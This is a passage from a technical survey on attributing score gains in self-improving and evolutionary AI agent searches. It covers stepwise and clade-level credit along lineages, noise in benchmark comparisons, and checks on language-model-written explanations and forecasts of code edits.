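Genetic programming, an older method that evolves programs by recombining and mutating code, often produces large amounts of inactive code. *Bridging Fitness With Search Spaces By Fitness Supremums* (2025) uses the term introns for instructions that don't contribute to the final output. Langdon (2017), in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, evolved programs for a small logic problem over thousands of generations. In one run, the programs grew until one reached the limit of a million elements, but on average only about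 500 elements affected the output. In a typical run, once the whole population had solved the problem, 99.6% of new programs differed from their main parent only in code feeding into a part whose output never changed.

Language models seem to cause less of this growth. In *CodeEvolve* (2025), the median edit made a program 4 to 16 lines longer, depending on the task, and 36–45% of accepted edits didn't lengthen it. But 86–94% of edits covered at least 80% of the parent's code, so a single mutation could easily mix useful and useless changes.

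An agent's logs can make some inactive edits easy to find, such as a tool that the agent never calls. But an unused tool can still have an effect because its description takes up context. When Gao and colleagues removed three modules that an agent didn't need for one GAIA task, it took the same steps and gave the same correct answer, but the input to its first model call shrank from 19,706 tokens to 12,953. Apparently useless code can also matter in ordinary programs. Liou and colleagues found an edit that made a program 1% faster, even though no later code read the data that the edit wrote to memory.

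### Spread out, or too few data to tell

We can conclude that no single edit is responsible for the gain if the data rule out a large effect for every edit. Finding no significant effects isn't enough, because a small experiment could miss an edit that produced most of the gain.

Ruling out a dominant edit takes about an eighth of the runs needed to detect each of the 30 edits. With 40,000 runs in a balanced factorial, each effect has a standard error of half a point, and simultaneous 95% confidence intervals for all 30 edits extend about 1.6 points either way. If every edit is truly worth half a point, the largest estimate will be about 1.5 points by chance, with an upper confidence limit of about 3. The researcher could then say that no edit accounts for much more than a fifth of the gain. This conclusion applies to agents with about half the edits, so it holds for the final variant only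 if interactions are small.

The finding that ExploreEQA had no dominant edit falls well short of this standard. The second-largest of the four estimated edit effects was 1.7 points, but the success rate with that edit had a standard deviation of 3.0 points over three passes. The edit's true effect could be 5 points, which is more than the agent's total measured gain of 3.3 points.

More runs won't help if the tasks are too easy to reveal a difference. *AURA* (2026) describes an ablation in which no component of an agent seemed to matter. The agent performed routine actions, such as sleeping at home at 6 a.m., which pass any reasonable check. Noise in the factual scores also exceeded the components' effects. On questions that required facts about the agent's surroundings, the complete system scored 0.64 and the basic version scored 0.07.

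Treating an uncertain effect as zero can lead developers to delete something useful. *Cortex* (2026) describes a system that evolves and prunes rules and skills for coding agents. The system removed a checklist whose estimated benefit on held-out scenarios was 11.1 points, with a confidence interval from −11.1 to 38.9. The paper acknowledges that one pass cannot distinguish a small effect from none. The system has an "unmeasured" verdict for items without usable evidence, but it gave no verdict to the one item in the experiment that should have received it, a skill the agent never opened.

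## Tracing a gain through the lineage and the archive

The archive also holds the lineage, the chain of parents from the final variant back to the seed, with a score for every agent in it. A reader can therefore see which edit coincided with which rise in score without running the benchmark again.

### Stepwise credit

To reconstruct a lineage, one looks up the final variant's parent, then that agent's parent, and so on back to the seed. Applying the stored diffs to the seed in order should reproduce the final variant's code exactly, which is a useful check that no diff is missing. Each edit then gets credit for the difference between the child's score and the parent's. If $s_0$ is the seed's score and $s_n$ the final variant's, the credits add up to the whole gain:

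$$s_n - s_0 = (s_1 - s_0) + (s_2 - s_1) + \dots + (s_n - s_{n-1}).$$

Every intermediate score is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The sum would be right even if the intermediate scores were random numbers, so a correct total is no evidence that the individual credits are correct. In the earlier hypothetical run, the edits for summarising messages, viewing files by line range and searching code get +8, −1 and +13, which add up to the full 20 points. Line-range viewing gets −1 even though the search almost never succeeded without it. Unlike Shapley values, these credits reflect only the order in which the search found the edits.

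Noise affects the credit for individual steps more than the total gain. If the measured score of agent $i$ has an error $\varepsilon_i$, the credit for its edit has an error of $\varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_{i-1}$. If an agent scores 6 points too high by luck, its own edit gets 6 points too much credit and the next edit gets 6 points too little. The total is affected only by the errors in the scores of the seed and the final variant, so it can be fairly accurate even when the credits for most steps are not.

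Selection also biases the score change measured at each step. A search that favors high scorers as parents tends to pick agents with lucky scores, so their children look worse by comparison on average. The average gain of 1.1 points per edit in He's reanalysis of the DGM may therefore be slightly too low. The gain from the last edit on a lineage tends to look too large, because the search picked the final variant for its high score and it has no child whose score could reveal the luck.

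### The DGM's winning lineage

Zhang and colleagues print the six diffs that led to the best agent on SWE-bench.

| Edit | What it does | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Patch check | Rejects a patch that is empty or changes only test files, and tries again, up to three attempts in all | Main program |
| Line ranges | Lets the agent view part of a file | Editing tool |
| String replacement | Replaces the command for overwriting files | Editing tool |
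| Summaries | Condenses older messages when the input is too long for the model | Code that calls the model |
| Candidates | Collects up to three patches, tests each one and has a language model help choose the best | Main program |
| Feedback | Shows the agent its earlier patches and their test results before a new attempt | Main program |

Each diff includes fingerprints of the file before and after the change, which link the three changes to the main program into one chain and the two changes to the editing tool into another. As written, each change depends on the earlier ones in its chain, so only 24 of the 64 possible combinations of the six edits can be built without rewriting code. Testing all 24 once on 60 tasks would cost about $8,400 at the DGM's usual price, and somewhat more in practice because the later agents use more computation per task.

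The paper's scores for individual agents allow a rough division of the gain. Node 24, the agent that introduced string replacement, scored 40.5%. It is probably the third agent on the winning lineage, because its description matches the third diff. If so, the first three edits together account for 20.5 of the 30 points gained, and the last three account for 9.5.

Even this division needs care because the DGM tested its agents on different numbers of tasks. Of the 60 tasks that every working agent attempted, 25 (42%) come from the Sphinx project. The 140 extra tasks for promising agents include none from Sphinx, so it makes up only 12.5% of the full 200. A child tested on 200 tasks can appear better or worse than a parent tested on 60 just because the mix of tasks differs. The comparison should use only the tasks that both agents attempted.

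Node 24 has many descendants, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as a key innovation that led to an explosion of others. But the DGM's selection rule favors high scorers. Among agents with no children yet, one scoring 40.5% is about four times as likely to become a parent as one scoring 23.3%. Node 24's many descendants therefore partly reflect its score, and it would have had some of them even if string replacement did nothing for later edits.

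Zhang and colleagues also compare node 24 with node 6, which took a different approach to finer-grained editing. Node 6 kept the old overwriting command and added options for changing single lines or pieces of text. It solved only 14 of the 60 tasks (23.3%), whereas node 24 must have solved at least 25 to qualify for the longer test. The difference is large enough to be real, but it may not be due to the editing method. The fingerprints show that node 6 started from the seed's editing tool, while string replacement was added to a tool that could already show line ranges.

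The paper's written proposals for these two nodes also appear to be swapped, since the one printed for node 6 is for string replacement. Anyone reconstructing a lineage should rely on the diffs, not the descriptions stored with them.

The winning lineage includes two dips, at iterations 4 and 56, where the child scored below its parent. Zhang and colleagues cite these as an example of the benefit of keeping weaker agents in the archive. Keeping them did allow the search to continue from those agents, but the dips don't show that the edits were harmful. Suppose each of the six edits truly added 5 points and each comparison used 60 tasks. With the usual 22% of tasks changing result, each step would have a standard error of about 6 points and would look like a loss one time in five. On average, 1.2 of the six steps would be dips, so two dips are not unusual.

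### Edits that ride along and edits that pay off later

A useful change can carry useless ones with it, which biologists call hitchhiking. The first three diffs in the DGM's lineage contain 196 lines of new tests for the agent's own code, which the agent has no reason to run while fixing a bug in Django. Stepwise credit doesn't separate these lines from the rest of the diff. They could still have helped the search, since a descendant that edits the agent's code can run them to check that it hasn't broken anything.

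A whole edit can also be inherited alongside a helpful one without improving the score itself. This may have happened among node 24's descendants, with line ranges inherited alongside string replacement. Most of the code in the summaries edit runs only after the model has rejected an input as too long. If the logs show that this rarely happened, any large change in score when that edit was added was probably noise.

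Stepwise credit also misses a mutation's later benefits. When the patch check was first added, the agent tried again only if its patch was empty or changed only tests. The candidates edit reused the patch check's retry loop but no longer stopped at the first valid patch, so the agent made three attempts at every task. The patch check's stepwise credit covers only what the loop did originally, while the effect of removing it from the final agent would also include the benefit of choosing among several candidates.

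The standard example of using knockouts, which disable one part at a time, to check a lineage comes from digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Complex Features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) gave these programs extra processing time for performing any of nine logic functions. The most complex, EQU, checks whether two numbers match bit by bit. It evolved in 23 of 50 populations, but in none of another 50 where only EQU was rewarded.

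The researchers had a complete record of ancestors, so they could follow one lineage through all 111 steps from the original program to the first that performed EQU. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. They then replaced the instructions in the evolved program one at a time with an instruction that does nothing, and checked which functions the program lost. The last mutation before EQU appeared did not produce the function alone, because EQU also depended on many instructions already in the program.

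One harmful mutation came immediately before EQU first appeared. When the researchers reversed it in the program that could perform EQU, the program lost the function. Stepwise credit would have counted this mutation as a loss and given the next one all the credit. Lenski and colleagues could detect its contribution because they could test altered programs with little computation and almost no noise. The same check on the DGM's lineage would mean testing all 24 combinations, with enough repeated runs to detect the effects.

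### What 121 recorded searches show

Pelleriti and colleagues analysed a dataset of runs called EvoTrace, which is detailed enough for this kind of tracing. It covers six mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square, and ten programming-contest problems in C++. The 121 runs used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models, with 100 iterations per run. The dataset records the source code, parent and score of each of 10,672 programs, and the exact prompt the model received. These searches evolved programs rather than agents, but the process of editing, scoring and selecting is much the same.

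Because winning lineages were short, only about one program in twenty was an ancestor of the winner. The best program typically appeared three-quarters of the way through the budget in mathematics and about halfway through in the contest tasks. Most of the other programs were on dead-end branches, but they may still have influenced the result because the prompts could include other programs from the archive.

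A lineage can explain a gain only if children benefit from what they inherit. *AgentGA* examines this by comparing children that inherit from a parent with children that start fresh. Gideoni and colleagues tested random sampling, in which no harness inherits anything. Its best harness did about as well as ShinkaEvolve's after repeated testing.

About 30% of all added lines restored lines that earlier edits had deleted, and the median gap between deletion and return was five iterations. In one run, an edit changed the cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. Four iterations later, another edit restored the original line, and the search then deleted and restored it again.

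The 30% figure probably overstates how much real work the searches repeated. The main text describes the lines as exact copies, but according to an appendix, the rate also counts lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as changes to comments or spacing. The share of returning lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs, but some growth is inevitable because deleted lines accumulate, leaving more for a new line to match.

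When a line is removed and later restored, it is unclear which edit deserves the credit. A tool that reports the latest change to each line would attribute the cooling rate to the edit that last restored it, while a search for its first appearance would attribute it to a much earlier edit. Comparing the seed with the final program avoids crediting changes that were later undone, but it also hides any that helped the search along the way.

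To test whether the big steps were repeatable, Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and gave a language model the same prompt ten more times for each. Nearly all the new programs ran, and almost none was identical to the original. Their median score was 76% of the original's. The researchers conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible even though the specific program is not.

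This conclusion is too strong because the 76% is a share of the breakthrough's total score, not of its gain over the parent. If the parent scored 0.70 and the breakthrough 1.00, a replay that scores 0.76 has recovered only a fifth of the gain. In one of the paper's examples, the replays reached 96% of the original score, yet the paper classifies the pattern as a return to the parent. A better measure would be the share of the gain that the replays recover.

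The researchers also rescored 30 contest runs on private tests that the search had never used. They counted nine runs in which both the public and private scores improved, and another nine in which the public score rose but the private score fell. On one problem, OpenEvolve's programs gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610. Rescoring every program in a lineage on held-out tasks can identify steps that were only luck or overfitting, and it takes fairly little work because a lineage of six edits has only seven agents to test.

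### Plotting the archive

Looking at all the branches can reveal patterns that aren't visible in a single lineage. *Code Evolution Graphs* (van Stein, Kononova and colleagues, 2025) plots each program by measured features of its code and connects it to its parent. The graph shows whether a jump in score came with a large change in the code, and whether separate branches moved towards similar programs. The paper found that repeated prompting tends to make code more complex, which sometimes hurts performance. A graph like this can help decide which edits to test, but like regression, it can't separate the effects of changes that always occur together.

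### Crediting an agent for its descendants

Clade-level credit tries to capture the later benefits that stepwise credit misses. A clade is an agent together with all its descendants. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, define an agent's clade metaproductivity as the expected score of the best agent that its clade will eventually contain. They estimate it by pooling all the test results in the clade so far:

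$$\widehat{\text{CMP}}(a) = \frac{\text{tasks solved by } a \text{ and its descendants}}{\text{tasks attempted by } a \text{ and its descendants}}.$$

Suppose agent A solves 16 of 60 tasks, and its three descendants solve 22, 24 and 26. Its sibling B solves 18, and B's three descendants solve 17, 18 and 19. B scores higher than A, but A's clade (A and its descendants) solves 37% of its tasks, compared with 30% for B's, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) would usually pick A as the next parent.

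Wang and colleagues tested the measure by checking how well it predicted the best score among an agent's descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks the correlation was 0.778, compared with 0.285 for the agent's own score, which guides the DGM. On Polyglot the correlations were 0.626 and 0.383. To avoid circularity, they left out the agent's own results and the whole branch that contained the best descendant.

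These correlations give more weight to agents with more test results. Without the weights, the SWE-bench figures are much closer, at 0.512 and 0.406. The clade measure also has an unfair advantage because it uses results from descendants, which don't exist yet when an agent is new. And each measure seems to have been tested on the archive from its own search, so some of the difference may come from the archives.

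The evidence that clade-level credit leads to better agents is weak. After 800 task evaluations, the HGM's best agent scored 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the DGM's scored 53.3%, a difference of two tasks.

Of the ways to attribute a gain, clade-level credit comes closest to testing whether the search would have failed without an edit. However, it credits an agent, which may contain many edits, and the agent's descendants may have succeeded entirely because of later changes. The HGM also runs more of its tests on agents that are doing well, which raises the pooled rate of a clade with a few strong members. Restarting the search many times from the agent and from its parent, as Ferguson and Lalejini did with small programs, would give much better evidence.

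### Lineages under a changing evaluator

Stepwise credit assumes that the parent and child took the same test. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes a search where this isn't always true. The search evolves agents that write papers, proofs or code along with the agents that judge them. A judge stays fixed for a while, and then a better one may replace it. When that happens, the system deletes all scores that depended on the old judge and rescores agents as needed.

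If such a replacement falls between a parent and its child, the difference between their scores combines the effect of the edit with the effect of the new judge. In the experiments, replacements permanently changed the ranking of agents. In a control that kept the old scores, the correlation between old and new rankings stayed at 0.90 or higher. Assigning credit properly would require rescoring the whole winning lineage with a single judge, preferably one that didn't guide the search.

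In the paper-writing archive, the winning lineage kept its place under a new judge, even though many other agents changed rank. This is some evidence that its edits did more than fit the old judge's preferences, although the new judge could share some of them.

Shared code makes the credits harder to interpret. In the search on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, 83% of accepted edits changed code that both the coder and the code reviewer used, compared with 90% on Polyglot. An edit that the system made to improve the reviewer could therefore have raised the coder's score. Measuring the two roles separately at each step, rather than averaging over them, would show this.

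### The same edit in separate branches

When the same mutation spreads in several isolated populations, biologists usually take it as evidence that the mutation helps, because it is unlikely to arise and spread so often by chance. The argument is weaker for evolved agents because language models don't propose edits at random. *Mutation Without Variation* reports that language models drift towards favoured programs even without selection, so an edit may keep appearing just because the model tends to write it.

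The DGM's winning lineage on Polyglot came from a separate run, but it also gained line-range viewing, string replacement and repeated attempts that use earlier test results. This overlap doesn't necessarily mean the edits are generally useful, because both runs used o1 to propose changes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) to write them. Claude may have reproduced a design it knew, since the editing tool in the Polyglot run has commands for replacing strings, inserting text and undoing edits, and Anthropic had already published a tool for Claude with commands of the same names.

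An edit's recurrence across branches suggests that it helped only if the edit appears more often than the model would produce it without selection. Suppose an edit appears in four of ten independent branches. If an unselected branch would have a 1% chance of containing it, the probability of seeing it in four or more is about two in a million. If the chance is 30%, the probability is 35%, and the recurrence is little evidence that the edit helped. Running the same search with parents chosen at random, regardless of score, would estimate this background rate. Comparing how often the edit appears among all proposals with how often it appears on winning lineages takes less compute.

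The branches must also be independent. Ten agents that inherited string replacement from node 24 count as one occurrence. If the system proposes the same edit in two branches after reading logs of the same failed task, the second occurrence adds less evidence than if a different failure had prompted it.

Recurrence is more useful as a source of repeated measurements. If an edit arises in five branches and each step has a standard error of 6 points, the average of the five credits has a standard error of about 2.7. The average also covers five different backgrounds, so it depends less on any particular combination of edits. But the five versions must be similar enough to count as the same edit, and nodes 6 and 24 show how differently two agents can implement the same goal.

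### When lineages mix

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search that lets one lineage learn from another through "cross-lineage hybridization." The system finds a task that two agents have attempted and at least one has failed. An agent that failed reads the log of the other's attempt, looks for a behavior worth adopting, and edits its own code to adopt it, without copying any of the other agent's source code.

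The archive lists only the edited agent as the child's parent, so it looks like a tree. But the child also depends on the agent whose log the system used for the edit, so the lines of influence form a network. If the idea came from that other agent's lineage, tracing the listed parents will never find its origin, and comparing source code may not find it either. Clade-level credit also misses the contribution, because the child isn't in the clade of the agent that supplied the idea. The idea can be traced only if the archive records which logs the system used for each edit.

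Recording the second parent doesn't settle how to divide the credit. Suppose the child scores 45%, the parent it modified scores 38%, and the agent whose log it read scores 41%. The new edit gets 7 points of credit when compared with the modified parent, but 4 when compared with the other agent. The credits along either path back to the seed add up to the same total, but the two paths divide that total differently among the edits.

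Liu and colleagues tested how much the search depends on this mixing. With a budget of 200 task evaluations on a subset of Polyglot, the full system raised the score from 50.8% to 93.2%, while a version without hybridization reached 74.6%. Removing another new feature, which lets an agent compare its own attempts at several tasks, gave 79.7%. HGM, which has neither feature, reached 77.9%, which is oddly higher than the score of the version that lacked only hybridization. The two features might interact, but results from single searches can also vary by several points, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few independent searches.

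## Explanations of changes written by language models

A lineage shows which edits led to the final variant, but someone still has to work out what each edit does and why it might have helped. A run can contain hundreds of diffs, so developers often leave this to a language model. The model can describe an edit, suggest why the score changed, or predict the results before the test. Each of these needs a different check, as the table shows for a hypothetical edit that lets an agent view part of a file.

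| What the model writes | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The viewing command now accepts a pair of line numbers | Read the diff or run the command |
| Causal claim | The score rose because long files no longer fill the context | Look in the logs for fewer full contexts, then remove the edit and see whether the failures return |
| Forecast | Tasks 12, 31 and 40 will go from failing to passing | Run the tasks and compare the forecast with a sensible guess |

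A model can describe an edit perfectly and still be wrong about whether it helped.

### Labelling what each edit does

Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model, deepseek-chat, label the edits in EvoTrace, their collection of 121 recorded searches. The model could give each edit one or more of nine labels.

| Label | What the edit does |
|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes only numbers or settings |
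| Local refinement | Adjusts a routine that keeps its role |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach |
| Composition | Adds a component alongside the existing ones |
| Efficiency | Computes the same result at lower cost |
| Bug fix | Corrects an existing error |
| Pruning | Removes a component |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing its behaviour |
| External dependency | Adds or drops an imported library |

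To check the model's labels, the paper's first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers. The two sets of labels matched exactly for 74.5% of the edits. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.77 over the nine labels, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good agreement for a task with blurry categories. However, the 200 edits came from only three runs, and the first author had drafted the categories, so an outside reader's labels might match the model's less often.

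According to the paper, external dependency was the only label that failed this check. This is surprising because an added library usually appears in the diff as an import line. A short program that searches for import lines would probably do better than the language model.

External dependency is also the label most strongly linked to higher scores. Its odds ratio for improvement is 3.58, compared with 1.61 for efficiency and 1.55 for architectural change. If 20% of other edits raised the score, an odds ratio of 3.58 would mean that about 47% of external dependency edits did. For architectural change, the figure would be 28%. But only 104 of roughly 10,500 edits have the external dependency label, and it is the label with the least support from the check.

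Even if every label were correct, these ratios would measure associations rather than causal effects. Most edits combine several kinds of change, and an improvement counts toward every label on the edit. For instance, one edit that the paper presents as an example of efficiency replaced a full sort with a faster partial one but also cut a limit on the number of attempts from 500 to 200, and either change could have raised the score.

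An edit's gain also depends on the parent, because a bad program is easier to improve. The paper's strongest example of an external dependency edit adds JAX and Optax, two libraries for numerical optimisation, and raises the score by 0.991. The parent seems to have contained only a placeholder that began "Paste your original program here", which the child replaced with a complete program. Almost any working program might have produced much of that gain.

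In another example, a change labelled a refactor moved a type definition earlier in a C++ program, and the score rose by 9,248. The label describes the diff but doesn't explain the gain, because a refactor by definition leaves behaviour unchanged. The parent probably didn't compile because it used the type before defining it.

The odds ratios also don't measure the size of an improvement or what it leads to later. Hyperparameter tuning, the most common label, isn't among the three with the highest ratios, yet it is 1.27 times as common on winning lineages as among all edits. As with code complexity, measuring the effect of each type of edit would require asking the model to make each type to the same parents.

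### Explanations written after the score is known

The labelling model in EvoTrace also marks certain lines as driving the change in score. The human check covered only the nine labels, and reading the diffs couldn't have confirmed these marks anyway.

A model that knows the score went up can find a reason in almost any edit. If it would explain a useless edit that got lucky just as convincingly, its explanation should hardly change anyone's opinion of the edit. The model usually has plenty of successes to cite. The typical edit in the DGM's run fixed about seven tasks and broke about six, so a model could cite about seven fixed tasks in support of an edit that did almost nothing overall.

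A researcher could measure how serious this problem is by giving the model false results for half of the edits, reporting each rise in score as a fall and each fall as a rise. Readers would then guess which explanations were based on real results. If they can't tell, the explanations contain no usable evidence about cause.

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE) gives a detailed example of an after-the-fact explanation. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to rebuild a damaged database. The seed agent solved it in one of two attempts. AHE then added eight rules to the system prompt and let the agent set time limits for shell commands. The new version solved the task twice, and so did every later version. The paper matches four of the eight rules to four mistakes in the failed attempt. For instance, the agent had guessed that each missing value was 100 times its row number, and one of the rules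 warns against generalising from a few visible examples.

The repeated success makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that those four rules were responsible. Nobody removed them to see whether the mistakes came back, and the seed had already solved the task once without them. The task was also not among the 14 that AHE predicted the rules would fix. The paper takes the unexpected success as a sign that the rules are general, but the same result would also have counted in the rules' favor if AHE had predicted it.

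Logs can make a causal claim much stronger if they show the edit taking effect. In another task, the agent had to render an image. It rendered the image correctly in both attempts but failed because it then deleted the file while tidying up. AHE added a prompt rule against such deletions and a guard in the shell tool that blocks them. In the next round, the agent again tried to delete the file in both attempts, but the guard blocked the deletion and the agent passed. The file was evidently saved by the guard rather than the rule. Removing the guard would test this more directly, but another explanation is unlikely for this one task.

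### AHE's predictions of fixes and regressions

AHE's language model must also record its predictions for each edit in a file called the change manifest before the test. The manifest also lists the changed files, the kind of failure the edit addresses, and the reason for changing this part of the harness rather than another. After the next round on all 89 tasks, the system compares the predicted fixes and regressions with the actual changes in results.

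Precision is the share of predictions that come true, and recall is the share of actual changes that the model predicted. The table shows the averages over nine rounds alongside the values expected from naming tasks at random.

| | Precision | Precision by chance | Recall | Recall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

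The paper's conclusion that the model predicts fixes about five times as well as chance relies on a baseline that is too easy to beat. The baseline picks at random from all 89 tasks, including those the agent already solves and therefore can't fix. Its precision of 6.5% implies that about 5.8 tasks improved per round. If only 30 tasks had room to improve, picking at random from those would give a precision of about 19%. The model's 33.7% would still be better, but by less than a factor of two.

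Some of these fixes would have happened without any edit. AHE's instructions describe tasks with one success and one failure as the most valuable to study. If an agent solves such a task half the time, it has a one-in-four chance of solving it twice in the next round without being changed, which would look like a fix. Running the old harness again and scoring the same predictions against its results would show how many fixes to expect from luck.

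The model's regression forecasts were hardly better than random guesses. Over the nine rounds, it made 43 predictions, got 5 right, and missed 40 other regressions. Random guesses would get about 2.4 right on average, and 5 or more right about one time in ten.

AHE's procedure probably explains part of this. The model has to base each edit on evidence from failed attempts, so it has detailed information about which tasks might benefit. To foresee the harm from a new prompt rule, it would have to predict how the rule might change dozens of attempts that currently succeed. Some regressions are also noise, because an agent can fail a task it usually solves, and nobody could predict those from the diff. For now, developers have to find regressions by testing.

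Even an accurate prediction may credit the wrong edit when several edits are made in the same round. AHE introduced the prompt rule against deletions and the shell guard together, and its manifest lists the same four predicted fixes for both, so the two edits must get the same verdict whatever happens to those tasks. The logs of the image task suggest that the guard deserved most of the credit there, but checking the manifest's predictions alone would have confirmed both edits. A useful edit can also appear to have failed if it fixes a task and another edit breaks it again, and the system may then revert the useful edit.

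A useless edit is more likely to survive if it comes with a long list of predicted fixes. If each task has a 6.5% chance of improving anyway, at least one task on a list of 14 will improve 61% of the time. The decision to keep an edit should therefore depend on how many of the listed tasks improve, compared with how many would improve without the edit.

Reverting edits too readily is also a mistake. Before the eighth iteration, AHE's score had fallen from 75.8% to 73.0%, a drop within the noise for two attempts per task. The model repaired the weak points of two earlier edits instead of reverting the edits, and the next version reached the run's best score of 77.0%.

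### Forecasts with probabilities

*Predict Before You Modify* (Xie, Xu and Jiang, 2026) has a language model give probabilities instead of a list of tasks, so its predictions show how confident it is. The system extends HyperAgents, a successor to the DGM in which agents can also change the way they modify themselves. Before each test, a forecasting program sends the model the current agent, its results, the proposed diff and the history of earlier edits. For each coding task, the model estimates the probability of four outcomes: the patch passes the tests, it fails them, the agent doesn't finish, or it finishes without a patch.

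If the child's expected score, corrected for past forecasting errors, is below the parent's, the agent may use the forecast to revise its edit once. The system then tests the child regardless of the final forecast. Every five generations, the agent rewrites the forecasting program based on its past errors.

The researchers score the forecasts by Brier loss. For outcomes $c$ with forecast probabilities $p_c$, the loss on one task is

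$$\sum_c (p_c - y_c)^2,$$

where $y_c$ is 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the others. A perfect forecast scores 0, and a certain but wrong one scores 2. For one edit and one Python task, the original program gave a 57% chance of success and a 34% chance of failing the tests. An updated program changed these to 32% and 58%. The patch failed the tests, so the loss on this task fell from about 0.77 to less than 0.3.

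Over five runs on Polyglot, proposed updates had a lower loss than the current program in 19 of 28 comparisons, all on edits made after the update. If the updates made no difference, they would do this at least 19 times in about 4% of cases, assuming independent comparisons. The forecasts probably improved, but this doesn't show that they were good. On one set of edits, an update reduced the average loss from 0.617 to 0.595. If 30% of attempts passed, 55% failed the tests and 15% didn't finish, someone who read no diffs and forecast these percentages for every task would have a loss of 0.585.

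Another experiment is more useful for attribution because it tests whether the forecasts depend on the edit. Xie and colleagues repeated the forecasts for 15 edits from runs on paper review and robotics, but hid the diff and the modified code. The loss was 16% lower for paper review and 20% lower for robotics when the diff was visible. The edit itself therefore gave the model some information about the results, beyond what it could infer from the parent's results and the history.

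Agents from the full system also did better than those from HyperAgents on 166 held-out coding tasks. The initial agent solved 16.27% of the tasks. Over five runs, the full system's median gain over that agent was 13.25 percentage points (22 tasks), compared with 5.42 points (9 tasks) for HyperAgents. But the forecasts may not account for the whole difference, because the full system can also revise its edits and used over three times as many tokens on average. When the researchers compared the two systems at equal token budgets during the search, the full system's lead in average best score fell from 46% to 11%.

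They also ran a version that revised every edit without a forecast, to separate the effect of forecasting from that of revision. In a typical run, its children solved an average of 29.25% of ten preliminary tasks, compared with 17.0% for HyperAgents and 29.5% for the full system. Revision alone could explain nearly all the improvement on this measure. Forecasts seemed to help more when the agent revised every edit after seeing a forecast, which raised the average to 36.5%. The full system had a higher average best score than revision without forecasts, but the confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

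Some forecasts were useful for simple reasons. In one case, an edit left text outside a string, which broke the agent's Python code. For every task, the model gave an 88% chance that the agent wouldn't finish. The agent then repaired the error, and the child solved 11 tasks.

The forecasting model usually adds a short explanation, but Xie and colleagues score only the numerical forecasts. A model could make fairly accurate forecasts by learning that most tasks keep their old result, while giving wrong reasons for the few that change.

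### What human experts see

To check these explanations, people need to be able to trace them to the code and results they describe. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for this. It shows all the programs in a run as a tree, colored by score, and highlights the path from the seed to any program the user selects. By default, it flags programs that score at least 15% above their parent. For each program, users can read a description of the intended change, written by the model that made the edit. They can also compare two programs' code side by side and ask a chat assistant to explain the code with notes on individual lines. A separate panel contains a model-written overview of promising and failed strategies.

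Twelve people with experience in algorithm design or optimisation tried EvoMaestro and the standard interface for ShinkaEvolve, spending 25 minutes on a task with each. On average, they rated EvoMaestro higher for understanding the run, at 6.20 out of 7 compared with 4.65. Their median workload rating was lower with EvoMaestro, at 3.08 compared with 4.25. The chat assistant got the highest average rating of any item.

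These are the participants' own impressions. The study didn't measure whether they could identify the edits that raised the score, and a fluent but false explanation could make someone feel well informed. Liang and colleagues warn that the generated explanations may be "plausible yet incorrect" and that experts may miss errors, especially outside their own field.

A longer trial by one of the paper's co-authors shows that an explanation can be useful without being right about the cause. The task was to route traffic in a computing cluster, with a limit of 50 seconds per program. According to the overview, programs that searched until a time limit had mostly failed. The co-author wondered whether the best programs were using all the available time, and found in the test results that none ran for more than 20 seconds. He told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the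 score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. The overview may have described the earlier attempts correctly, but anyone who concluded that searching up to a time limit doesn't work would have missed this improvement.

The interface also groups programs by similarity. By default, it compares the models' descriptions and reasoning instead of the code. Two programs can therefore appear close together because the models described them in similar words, even if the code does different things. Users can compare the code instead, which is a sensible precaution before treating two edits as the same.

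### Testing the edit and testing the reason

*Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires evidence from the agent's behaviour as well as the proposer's rationale. The same model runs the agent and proposes the edits. The system first groups failed attempts by what the grader rejected and what the agent did to cause the rejection. The model then proposes several small edits, each with a record of the failure it targets, the part of the harness it changes, the expected effect and the risk of regressions.

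The system accepts an edit only if it raises the number of passes on at least one of two sets of tasks and lowers it on neither, however good the model's reasons sound. The model sees the failures from only one set. The system tests each proposal separately, so edits proposed together don't share credit as they do in AHE. It then merges the accepted edits, but the merged harness doesn't have to pass the same test before it replaces the old one. Two edits that help separately could interfere with each other.

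The final harness did better than the initial one on both sets in all nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks. With MiniMax M2.5 on Terminal-Bench 2, for instance, the overall pass rate rose from 42.2% to 53.9%. Zhang and colleagues call the second set held-out but use it to help decide which edits to keep, so selection bias may have inflated these gains. The rule is also fairly lenient, because a useless edit has a slightly better than even chance of scoring no lower on each set, so more than a quarter would pass.

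This test can support the claim that an edit helped, but it doesn't check the model's explanation of why. One accepted edit added an instruction for the MiniMax agent to create the required output file as early as possible. In an example from the logs, the agent finished without writing its answer to a file under the old harness, but wrote and checked the file under the new one. A stronger test would count how often the agent fails for lack of an output file, with and without this edit, over all the tasks. Self-Harness already groups failures by cause, so this would take little extra work. If the pass rate rises but the agent leaves out the file as often as before, the model was wrong about why the edit works, though the edit may well be worth keeping.

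## Shortcuts, extra computation and tuning as sources of a gain

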